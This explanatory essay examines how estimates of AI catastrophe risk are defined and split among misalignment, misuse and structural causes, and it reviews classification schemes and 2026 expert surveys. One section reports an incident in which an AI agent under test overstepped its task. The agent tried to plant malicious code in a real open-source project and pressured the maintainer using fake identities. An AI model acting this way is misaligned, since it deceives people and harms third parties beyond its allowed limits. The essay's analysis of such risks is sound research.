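# Dividing total AI risk among misalignment, misuse and structural causes

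## Total AI risk and what it means to divide it

Researchers and executives in artificial intelligence often state a probability that the technology will end in catastrophe, casually called p(doom). Many of them also divide this risk among AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended, people who use AI to do harm, and social conditions such as a race between companies or countries. The division matters to anyone choosing between technical research and work on laws and institutions. But people often don't define clearly the total they are dividing, which makes the shares hard to interpret.

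### What fixes a total risk

Total AI risk is the probability that AI leads to a stated catastrophe by a stated date. To estimate it, a forecaster has to decide what counts as the catastrophe, by when it must happen, and how much precaution to assume the world takes in the meantime. Many well-known estimates leave at least one of these open. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from 10–20 per cent (the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton) to 99.9 per cent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). It explains that they are hard to compare because many have no date attached, "doom" can mean extinction or permanent disempowerment, and the numbers depend heavily on assumptions about how institutions will respond. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) similarly objects that the term can refer to AI killing everyone within 5 to 10 years, within 80 to 200 years, or shortly after the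 arrival of superintelligence, which are separate disputes. For example, people who disagree about the risk over the next decade may actually disagree about whether language models can lead to human-level AI at all.

Estimates of total AI risk can vary enormously depending on which outcome is forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports one panel of AI experts' probabilities for two outcomes by the same date, so the two can be compared fairly directly. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 in which more than 10 per cent of people die within five years was 1 per cent if AI progresses slowly and 5 per cent if it progresses rapidly.

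Extinction is an even stricter test. Permanent loss of control is a different kind of outcome, since AI systems could govern the world while most people go on living in it. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so one answer covers both. Barnard points out in *Taboo P(doom)* that when the two are combined, two people can hold the same p(doom) even though one expects everyone to die and the other expects a slow loss of influence in which nobody does. Preventing these outcomes plausibly takes different work.

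A headline figure can also cover only part of the total risk. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a reply to a book on why superintelligence would almost certainly cause extinction, gives a p(doom) of 2.6 per cent. This figure covers only misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone. The essay puts about 8 per cent on other uses of AI that end in extinction or permanent disempowerment.

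Estimates of total risk also depend on the end date, even when the scenario and the definition of catastrophe stay the same. In the Forecasting Research Institute's rapid-progress scenario, the median expert's probability that more than 10 per cent of people die in an AI-related catastrophe is 1 per cent by 2030, 5 per cent by 2050 and 10 per cent by 2100. In the slow-progress scenario, the figures for the same years are 0.08, 1 and 2 per cent.

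The time frame of a risk estimate is easily lost when others repeat it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10 per cent "within the next decade". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes this but a few lines later calls it a chance of destruction by 2030, which is about six years too early.

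Estimates of risk by a given date also depend on what has to happen by then. In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord dated a catastrophe from the point of no return, when humanity loses its long-term potential, even if the deaths come later. A forecaster who dates catastrophes from the deaths will count fewer by 2100 than Ord does.

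The assumption people most often leave unstated is how much precaution humanity will take. Ord's book *The Precipice* put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, from all sources and not only AI, at one in six. He told Wiblin and colleagues that this figure already includes his guess that humanity will recognize the dangers and act on them. If he assumed instead that people would mostly keep ignoring the risks, his figure for the same outcome and century would double to about one in three.

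Ord preferred one in six as his headline figure because it is a best guess about what will happen, which is what a probability normally means. He found "business as usual" hard to define, since it could mean that effort stays at today's level or that it keeps growing at today's rate. An all-things-considered forecast is also awkward, because it has to account for whether people will follow the forecaster's advice.

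Survey researchers can instead ask for both numbers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had experts rate 24 kinds of AI risk under two scenarios, one in which organisations and governments add no new AI-specific precautions and one in which they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses by 2030, a far lower bar than extinction. With precautions, the average probability of catastrophe from misalignment fell by 8 percentage points to 9 per cent. For competitive races it fell from 16.6 to 7 per cent, and for weapons and cyberattacks from 21 to 12. Because precautions did not reduce every risk by the same proportion, the division of risk can change along with the total. The researchers kept the scenario descriptions short, and they concede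 that different experts may have imagined quite different policies.

A single word can introduce the assumption into a survey question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a Harvard audience's answers to a question adapted from Grace and colleagues, with "unimpeded" added in parentheses. The audience's median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 per cent, while the median among the AI researchers in the earlier survey was 5 per cent. It is unclear how much of that gap the extra word explains, because the audience had chosen to attend an event on AI risk and the surveys were more than two years apart.

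Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about AI, objects to p(doom) partly because it isn't conditional on what people do. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a thread in which he writes that "you want action-conditional doom", meaning the probability of catastrophe given that people take a particular course. This seems right for anyone deciding what to do. The unconditional number still has meaning, but anyone who quotes one should say that it depends on a guess about how people will behave.

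### Where the three causes come from

Total AI risk is usually divided into three parts. Misalignment means an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Misuse means a person or group deliberately uses AI to cause harm. A structural cause is a condition of society, such as a race between developers, that makes harm more likely without anyone intending it.

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), an article on the law and security site Lawfare, introduced the scheme. Analysts then mostly sorted AI risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, which is either a person misusing the technology or a system behaving in an unintended way, when the chain of causes is often much longer. Their historical example is the First World War. On one reading of its origins, European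 railways contributed to the outbreak even though they ran as designed and nobody misused them, because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all.

Their other example is a fatal crash of a self-driving Uber car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make it a plain technical accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that brake off. They feared that an oversensitive braking system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Better engineering might have helped, but the career and market pressures would have remained.

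AI can also change the circumstances in which people make decisions. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track hidden missiles and submarines, a government with purely defensive aims might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that AI would have raised the risk of the resulting war even if no AI system were directly involved in it. Whether such a war counts as AI risk affects the total as well as how it is divided. The Forecasting Research Institute says its catastrophe question is about harm "directly caused by AI", and a forecaster who interpreted "directly" strictly would exclude such a war.

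In 2019, "accident" covered any harm from a system behaving in unintended ways, including a car misreading the road. Misalignment, the category now used in its place, is narrower and concerns a system's goals. Structure was also originally a perspective, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed to complement accident and misuse. They expected it to apply to events that at first look like straightforward cases of either. When forecasters instead treat structure as a third category with its own percentage, they have to decide where events like the Uber crash belong, and such hard cases are common.

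### Three questions in one

The question "How much of the risk is misalignment?" can mean at least three things, so a person can answer one version while the listener thinks they are answering another.

Dividing total AI risk may mean asking which category a catastrophe would belong to if it happened. To answer, a forecaster needs a sorting rule that puts each possible catastrophe into exactly one category. A category's assigned share is the fraction of the total risk that falls in it. Ord calls this dividing the risk into silos. The shares depend on the rule, and forecasters do not always say what theirs is. For example, Ord's table gives "unaligned artificial intelligence" a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* describes three ways to read this entry. The entry might cover every route by which AI could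 cause a catastrophe, only some routes because the rest are negligible, or only some routes even though the rest are substantial, in which case the table leaves out the rest.

The same words may instead ask about removal: how much of the risk would disappear if misalignment were gone and all else stayed as it was? That fraction is the attributable fraction. Ord's illustration is war between great powers. He imagines a button that guarantees there will be none this century, and guesses that pressing it would remove about a tenth of all existential risk, since countries at peace cooperate better and build fewer weapons. A tenth of one in six is one in sixty. Yet his table of separate risks gives nuclear war only 1 in 1,000. The two entries are not quite the same thing, as great powers can fight without nuclear weapons, but most of the difference comes from the question. Great-power war does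 its damage largely by making other dangers worse, and a table of silos records that damage under the other dangers. (Attributable fractions, as Ord also says, need not add up to one.)

Finally, the question may be whether another researcher or another million dollars would lower the risk most by going to misalignment. The size of each cause is only one factor in the answer. The usual framework, which *A Critique of The Precipice* summarises, multiplies a problem's importance by its tractability (how much progress extra work would make) and its neglectedness (how little work others are doing).

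A cause can have a large attributable fraction even if more effort on it would reduce the risk very little. Ord warns that a risk factor may be very big, but that almost everything may affect it, so that any one person's contribution is tiny. Effort can also fail because the available methods don't work. While writing his book, Ord was surprised to learn that none of the asteroid deflection methods under discussion would work on an asteroid large enough to threaten humanity's survival. More money for those methods would therefore remove none of the risk from such asteroids, even though eliminating the asteroids would remove all of it.

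A funder usually needs to know where to direct effort. Most published splits appear to sort risk by cause instead, so a reader who wants to use one has to work out what it implies about effort.

### An example with 100 futures

An invented example with 100 equally likely futures helps to keep the questions apart. The catastrophe is the death of more than 10 per cent of people by 2100, and people in each future take whatever precautions they would actually take. The catastrophe happens in 20 of the futures, so the total risk is 20 per cent.

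| What the catastrophe needs | Futures out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Misalignment only | 2 |
| Misalignment and a race | 6 |
| Misuse only | 3 |
| Misuse and a race | 5 |
| Structural causes only | 4 |
| **All catastrophes** | **20** |

"Needs" means that removing any one of the causes named in a row would prevent the catastrophes in that row. In the six futures with misalignment and a race, for instance, a developer might release a system with dangerous goals because a rival is about to release its own. Without the race, the developer would have tested for longer and found the fault, and if the system's goals had been harmless, the hasty release would have done no great damage. In the five futures with misuse and a race, a company might rush out a model without the safeguards that would have stopped a terrorist group from using it to help build a weapon. The race is itself a structural cause.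 The last row is for catastrophes like the nuclear war that Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe, where no system has the wrong goals and nobody sets out to use AI for harm.

Nothing in the table is uncertain or in dispute. Even so, the questions about sorting, removal and effort will get different answers from it.

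## Where misalignment, misuse and structural causes begin and end

A catastrophe counts as misalignment because of an AI system's goals, as misuse because of a person's intentions, and as structural because of the incentives and circumstances that people face. These are different features of an event, so a single catastrophe can fit all three categories or none.

### What each definition covers

Misalignment means that an AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend, regardless of whether they were careless, unlucky or fully aware of the danger. The definition excludes honest mistakes by the AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) gives the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance.

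Misuse requires that somebody wants the harm, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. A terrorist who uses an AI system to design a virus is misusing the system. A company that releases a risky system to make money is not, even if it knows that people might die, because the deaths would not help it make money.

Structural causes can lead to harm without a faulty system or a malicious person, because a race between developers can push even competent and well-meaning ones into decisions that end badly.

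A single event can meet all three definitions. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This would be both misalignment and misuse. If the developer had also neglected security to keep up with a rival, the theft would have a structural cause as well.

The power grid accident may fit none of the three categories. The agent had the right goal, nobody meant any harm, and there may have been no pressure to cut corners. A three-way split that adds up to 100 per cent therefore either leaves out such mistakes or puts them in the wrong category. Such mistakes may add little to the total risk in practice. Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than from misuse or misalignment, because no adversary is involved and ordinary safety engineering,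 such as testing, works well.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, deals with the overlap by describing each risk along seven separate dimensions. These include whether anyone intends the harm, whether it comes from humans, AI or both, and whether its causes form a linear chain or work through feedback loops and cascades, which people often call structural risk. Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, for example, count as intentional, human and linear.

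If these categories are separate dimensions, an event can be both misuse and structural, just as a person in a census can be both left-handed and over 60. Researchers can ask about each category separately in a survey, as Saeri and colleagues did with their 24 overlapping kinds of risk. To divide total risk among the categories, they also need a rule for assigning events that fit more than one.

### Is a known side effect an accident?

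In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger argued that most existential risk from AI fits neither category in the older division between accidents and misuse. He compared this risk to climate change and expected that, without regulation, companies would deploy AI recklessly because much of the potential damage would fall on other people.

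Krueger expected most people, being somewhat selfish, to accept some risk of catastrophe in return for a large personal benefit. He thought "misuse" was the wrong word for this because almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He also rejected "accident", because it makes the outcome sound unpredictable when the people involved knew about the danger or should have known. He told one critic that "a known side-effect is not an accident". Seb Farquhar, another commenter, took the argument to be that negligent but unintended catastrophes lie between the two categories and might make up most of the risk.

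Rohin Shah, later first author of the Google DeepMind paper, replied that people do blame companies for accidents. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes were accidents, and the public held Boeing responsible. Shah thought "structural" was the term that suggested no particular person or organisation had done wrong. Krueger agreed this was a good point, but he worried that people who hear "accident" will think developers just need to be more careful, and will overlook the incentives that push them to be less cautious.

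Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also thought Krueger was reading too much into the word "accident". The US president's commission on Three Mile Island called the nuclear meltdown there an accident and still assigned plenty of blame. If an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most kinds of work, kills everyone, the people who switched it on either wanted that to happen or didn't. Byrnes's more substantial reason for keeping some version of the distinction was that newcomers tend to assume he means the first possibility, even after he has told them many times that he means the second.

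Krueger answered that intentions are incomplete, so it can be unclear whether a system did what its designers intended. In Byrnes's own example, two countries each use AGI to try to win a war, and between them the systems kill everyone. The generals wanted their systems to fight but did not want this result. Byrnes would not call it an unintended-behaviour accident, nor would he necessarily call either side a bad actor. He therefore agreed with Krueger that accident and misuse make a poor dichotomy for existential risk from AGI. They still seemed to disagree about how common such cases are. Byrnes saw them as edge cases that one can usually put aside, since a power-seeking system that kills everyone is clearly doing something its designers never wanted.

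Replacing "accident" with "misalignment" removes most of the argument about blame, because a system can have unintended goals whether its developers were unlucky or reckless. But if a race with competitors made them reckless, we still have to decide how much of the resulting catastrophe to attribute to that race.

### Structure as a perspective

One response is to give structure no share of the risk. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone treat structure primarily as a perspective on risk, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe had proposed. Clarke and Whittlestone compare AI risk to the risk of avalanches. Many different hikers might set one off, and stopping all of them is probably very hard, so it may work better to look at how steep the trails are. For AI, the steep trail is an incentive that makes harmful actions more likely no matter who is in charge.

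From this perspective, misuse can have structural causes too. For example, researchers may publish a model because publishing is good for their reputations, and someone else may then use it to produce misinformation on a large scale. Clarke and Whittlestone conclude that if structure is only a perspective, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural. They would ask how important structural causes are for a particular risk, or how much changing the incentives would reduce it. Anyone who still wants a structural category can define it as the risks in which structural causes are especially important, but Clarke and Whittlestone warn that its boundaries will be vague.

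This is a good objection to an assigned share, but it doesn't rule out an attributable fraction. Even if every catastrophe has some structural cause, we can meaningfully ask how many would still happen without the race.

The argument also seems to apply to the other two categories, since anyone can ask about any catastrophe what the AI systems were trying to do and whether somebody wanted the harm. But structural causes are present more often, because few people build powerful technology without some commercial, military or career incentive. A forecaster who counts every catastrophe with a structural cause as structural will probably agree with Krueger that structure accounts for most of the risk. Another forecaster may expect the same futures but give structure a small share, because they reserve the category for catastrophes with no other cause.

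In a later comment on the post, Clarke doubted that the categories were much use. A commenter had objected to calling the Uber crash simply an accident, arguing that the engineers must have realised that disabling the emergency brake would probably make the car less safe. Clarke agreed and wrote that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture. One could label an event by the cause mostly responsible, but Clarke found it unclear what "mostly" would mean.

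Another comment in the same thread offers a finer scale from law. It has five grades: intent, oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of one), negligence (a chance the person should have known about) and accident (a chance nobody could have expected the person to know about). This fits Krueger's complaint well, because a developer who releases a dangerous system under competitive pressure is usually somewhere in the middle. However, the scale only measures what people knew and wanted, not a system's goals or the pressures on its developers. It could therefore make the boundary of misuse more precise but could not replace the other two categories.

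### How other schemes would change the shares

Researchers have proposed many other ways to categorise AI risk, and Chin finds the choice of categories "fairly subjective". The choice can greatly change the share of risk assigned to a category, even when two schemes give that category the same name.

Shah and colleagues sort AI risks into four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They chose these areas to group problems with similar remedies, and they say the areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. A forecaster who used them for a percentage split would probably get a low figure for structural risks, because the paper defines these strictly. A harm is structural only if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have been enough to prevent it. This excludes many catastrophes to which an AI race contributed.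 Even so, Shah and colleagues call structural risks "a much bigger category". They leave these risks out of their plans mainly because each one may need its own solution and AI developers are badly placed to provide it, so the omission doesn't imply that they think structural risks are unlikely.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) also has four categories, but divides risks differently. Malicious use is close to misuse, and rogue AI is close to misalignment. The other two are the AI race, which covers competitive pressure to deploy unsafe systems or hand over control to them, and organisational risks, which cover accidents at companies with a weak safety culture. Because these two categories concern the conditions in which people build AI, they can include many events that others would call misalignment. For example, a company that releases a dangerous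 system because it is afraid of falling behind closely fits the definition of the AI race. A forecaster using these categories could therefore assign rogue AI a much smaller share of total risk than another forecaster assigns to misalignment, even if both expect the same number of systems to escape human control.

A third scheme on Chin's list divides risk into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, the same headings the International AI Safety Report uses. "Malfunction" can cover ordinary errors as well as unintended goals, so, all else equal, its share should be at least as large as the share for misalignment. That difference would not be evidence of disagreement about how likely AI systems are to have bad goals.

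Two schemes for dividing AI risk classify harm from interactions between AI systems differently. *Risk Decomposition*, a chapter section from an AI safety textbook, divides risks by who is responsible and puts harm from AI systems interacting with one another under misalignment. Shah and colleagues put harm from interactions among people, organisations and AI systems under structural risks, though they acknowledge that other researchers count many of these problems as alignment failures. If such interactions account for much of the danger, the two schemes will give very different shares for misalignment.

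### Three hard cases

Some catastrophes are difficult to place even with the definitions written down. The table shows where three of them would go.

| Catastrophe | Misalignment, misuse or structural | Shah and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A race leads a company to release a system with bad goals | Misalignment and structural | Usually misalignment | AI race or rogue AI |
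| A leader seizes power with obedient AI | Misuse | Misuse, or no category if the leader runs the developer | Malicious use |
| People gradually lose influence though every system obeys | Structural | Structural | AI race |

In the hasty release, the system has goals that nobody intended, and it went out untested because of the race. Both descriptions are true, and no further fact about the event would show that either is the real cause. Under the strict test in Shah and colleagues, the classification depends on what other companies would have done. The release counts as misalignment if aligning this one system would have prevented the disaster. But if a rival was about to release a system with the same fault, aligning the first would only have delayed the disaster, and the same release would count as structural.

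Whether seizing power with obedient AI counts as misuse depends on whose intentions the definition considers. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the use of AI surveillance and censorship to concentrate power permanently as malicious use. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly warns that if AGI gives its owner a decisive advantage, a person or group that gains control of it could take over the world for malevolent ends. Shah and colleagues, however, define misuse as harm that a user causes against the developer's intent. If the head of the company that built the system uses it to stage a coup, the developer intended exactly what happened, so the coup is neither misuse nor a mistake. It isn't misalignment either, because the system obeyed, and it isn't structural, because stopping one person would have prevented it. A forecaster who divides total risk among these four areas could easily leave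 out such a coup.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that reliably does what people want will also do it for people with terrible aims. They think this trade-off between misalignment risk and misuse risk is avoidable in principle. Where it occurs, progress on alignment would shift some of the risk from misalignment to misuse, so total risk would fall by less than misalignment risk does.

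A would-be dictator might also fail to align the system and lose control of it. Rob Bensinger, in the discussion under Krueger's post, would call this an accident, because what someone wanted to do with an AI system matters little if they cannot control it. That rule is reasonable for someone who studies how such disasters unfold, but an official trying to keep powerful AI away from would-be dictators has an equally good reason to call the same case misuse. If the coup succeeds without mass deaths, a forecaster who defines catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of people will not count it at all.

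The gradual loss of human influence is the clearest example of a purely structural catastrophe. Companies and armies hand decisions to AI systems because those that refuse will fall behind. Clarke and Whittlestone note that this can happen without malice or incompetence. *Risk Decomposition* allows that civilisation could move in a direction nobody intended even if each system is aligned and people use it responsibly.

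Forecasters may still classify it as misalignment. One of the stories that Clarke and Whittlestone cite as an example has "alignment failure" in its title. The classification depends largely on what it means for a system to obey. An AI manager that raises profits as its owners asked has followed its instructions, but the owners may also have wanted their grandchildren to have some say in the economy. If "intend" in the phrase "goals that its developers and users did not intend" refers only to what they asked for, the system is aligned, but it may not be if the word covers everything they cared about.

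### A model that attacked a real software project

An event in July 2026 raises the same difficulties on a small scale. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set several AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project. It created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

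Misuse is the easiest category to rule out. The testers had asked for hacking and had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developer's safety filters. But they wanted the agent to attack a simulated network, and nobody told it to deceive anyone.

Whether the event was misalignment depends partly on whether one considers the agent's means as well as its final goal. The agent was trying to solve the challenge, as the testers intended, but in a way they had not intended. Someone who considers only the final goal could call this an aligned system with poor supervision. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) uses a broader definition, under which an aligned model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits on its task. By that definition, the attack was clearly a failure of alignment.

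It could also have been a mistake, if the agent believed that its targets weren't real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated replays, the model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the test, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. This makes an honest mistake a less convincing explanation, and brings the event closer to misalignment as Shah and colleagues define it. Their definition requires that the system knowingly causes harm, but they interpret "knowingly" very broadly.

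Other observers might blame the organisation that ran the test. UK AISI reports that faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and it was too slow to reconsider the risk of internet access as models became more capable. These failings would fit the category of organisational risks in the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues. They are also partly structural, since open internet access and disabled filters were common practice in such tests.

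The test conditions do not fully explain the attack. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, so it stayed within bounds in most runs despite having the same internet access. Some of those nine runs also had correct instructions. Misalignment is probably the best single label, because the agent chose a harmful method that nobody had asked for. But it could not have reached the project without internet access, and an engineer deciding how to run the next test could reasonably classify the event by that access.

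## What expert surveys say about the size of each risk

Nobody appears to have asked experts in 2025 or 2026 to divide AI risk among its causes by percentage, with a rule for catastrophes that fit several categories. Two large surveys published in 2026 come close. In one, experts gave a separate probability of catastrophe for each of 24 AI risks. In the other, they estimated the chance of a global catastrophe from AI and from any cause, which gives AI's share of the total. The most recent survey that divides AI risk itself among causes is from August 2020.

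Polls about policy do not show how large experts think each risk is. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could take that position mainly out of fear of misaligned systems, terrorists or an arms race.

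### The chance of catastrophe from 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. Almost half of those who gave an employer worked at universities, and only nine worked at companies that build the most advanced AI.

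Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. An expert who put 20 points on the top level gave that risk a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by then. The table shows the average for six of the risks in the scenario without new precautions.

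| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (per cent) | Experts in the area | Closest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5 | 120 | Any |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0 | 84 | Misuse |
| Power centralisation | 18.0 | 80 | Structural or misuse |
| Misalignment | about 17 | 125 | Misalignment |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6 | 68 | Structural |
| False information | 12.8 | 71 | Mistakes |

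"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception, hacking, weapons design and self-copying. "Power centralisation" means AI concentrates power and wealth among the people who own or control it, and "competitive dynamics" is the race between developers or states. The last column matches the three causes only roughly, because the researchers did not design their categories for a three-way split.

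The order of the top five risks is uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1 to 27.5 per cent, which includes the averages for the other four. These intervals show only how much an average might change with a different sample of similar experts, so they don't account for the possibility that the experts as a group are wrong. The results suggest that experts consider these five risks about equally likely to cause a catastrophe, but they don't establish which is the largest.

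The study's ranking can mislead anyone who only wants to know about catastrophes, because it uses average severity across all five levels of harm. A risk that will very probably do moderate damage can therefore rank above one that will probably do little but might do an enormous amount. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, includes false information but not misalignment among the five most severe risks, even though the experts thought misalignment more likely to end in catastrophe.

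### A low bar for catastrophe

The top level of harm in the Delphi study includes events that most people in the p(doom) debate would not call doom. In its announcement of the results, the University of Queensland (2026), where some of the researchers work, lists a million deaths, $100 billion in losses and the "global collapse of democracy and civil rights", any one of which qualifies. According to the rating scale that MIT FutureTech published, experts had to rate a risk that could do several types of harm by the most severe one. A risk that kills nobody could therefore be rated catastrophic for its financial losses alone.

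An expert who added up losses over the whole period could reach the financial threshold through many ordinary frauds and thefts, without any single disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, whether or not AI was involved. Five years at that rate would come to more than $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues originally set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some risks already do more damage than that every year.

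The different kinds of harm also make it harder to compare causes. The 18 per cent for power centralisation may mostly reflect fears of a permanent dictatorship, while the 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks may mostly reflect deaths or financial losses. The published averages do not separate these kinds of harm. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. On a stricter scale, the risks could rank differently.

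### Why the 24 figures cannot be added

Dividing each of these probabilities by their total doesn't give its share of the overall risk, mainly because one catastrophe can count under several headings. The five highest add up to about 94 per cent, so this calculation would turn misalignment's 17 per cent into a share of 18 per cent.

The dangerous-capabilities category most clearly mixes different causes, because the definition that experts saw covers mass harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and plain failures. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Counting the whole dangerous-capabilities category as misalignment would raise misalignment's share from 18 to 41 per cent, even with the same expert answers.

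Competitive dynamics, meaning the race between developers, also overlap with other risks. The definition refers to the increased danger that competitors release unsafe systems, and the harm from an unsafe system would probably also fall under another risk on the list. In written comments, experts named race pressures and the advantage of being first as factors behind the most severe risks. The 16.6 per cent for competitive dynamics therefore can't be a share of risk separate from the others.

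The researchers also did not ask for the chance that at least one of these catastrophes happens. For the five highest risks, it could be anywhere from 21.5 per cent, if the other four lead to catastrophe only when dangerous capabilities do, to 94 per cent, if no two of the catastrophes happen together. If the five were independent, the chance of avoiding all of them would be 0.785 × 0.79 × 0.82 × 0.83 × 0.834, or about 35 per cent, which leaves a 65 per cent chance of at least one. Saeri and colleagues think the outcomes are probably correlated, which would put the chance below 65 per cent.

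The averages for all 24 risks add up to more than 210 per cent, since 18 of them are above 10 per cent and the remaining six are above 5. The total can exceed 100 per cent because it represents the expected number of categories in which a catastrophe happens, which here is more than two. A single event could count in more than one category.

Even without overlap, shares calculated this way would depend on how finely the researchers had divided each subject. Their list has one entry for misalignment, three for misuse and six for social, economic and environmental harm. If they had asked about deception and power-seeking by AI systems separately, misalignment would have added two numbers to the sum instead of one. The shares would also combine the opinions of different groups of experts, because up to 125 rated misalignment and only 68 rated competitive dynamics.

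One question in the study avoids this last problem because all the experts saw the full list and chose the three risks that most concerned them over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent of experts, followed by power centralisation at 23.5 per cent and large-scale disinformation and surveillance at 22.1 per cent. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality were each chosen by 21.6 per cent. These votes don't measure how much more likely an expert thinks one catastrophe is than another, but they do show how little the experts agree, since nearly three-quarters of them left even the most popular choice out of their top three.

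The absolute probabilities may well be too high. Many experts nominated themselves or joined through colleagues, and people worried about AI may be more willing to answer a long survey about it. Each expert also rated their own field, which they may consider especially dangerous. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than do superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Exaggeration could also distort the comparison between risks, because there's no particular reason to expect specialists in every field to exaggerate by the same proportion. Experts also disagreed more about risks without historical precedents, such as misalignment and power centralisation, than about risks like cybercrime.

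### AI's share of all catastrophic risk

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about much deadlier events in the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Panel members estimated the probability of a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of people, first for AI-related catastrophes and then for those from any cause, and the institute divided the first estimate by the second for each person. The median expert attributed 67 per cent of this century's catastrophic risk to AI if AI progresses rapidly, and about 30 per cent if it progresses slowly. In the rapid scenario AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work, while in the slow one it is still only a capable assistant.

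AI's share of the total risk seems to differ between scenarios because the risk from AI changes while other risks stay about the same. In the rapid scenario, the median probabilities by 2100 were 10 per cent for an AI catastrophe and 15 per cent for a catastrophe from any cause, which leaves about 5 per cent for other causes. In the slow scenario, the median for AI was 2 per cent. If that is 30 per cent of the total, the total is just under 7 per cent, which again leaves about 5 per cent for other causes. This check is rough because it treats medians from separate questions as if they were one person's answers.

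The Forecasting Research Institute also collected forecasts with no assumption about the speed of progress. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' median estimates of risk by 2100 as 5 per cent from AI and 10 per cent from any cause, so AI's share would be about half.

Choosing among these shares requires a view about how fast AI will progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' claims that superintelligence is imminent. Someone who believes those leaders should give more weight to the rapid scenario and its higher share for AI.

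None of these percentages divides AI risk by cause. An expert who attributes two-thirds of catastrophic risk to AI might think nearly all of that share comes from misaligned systems, or nearly all from terrorists using AI.

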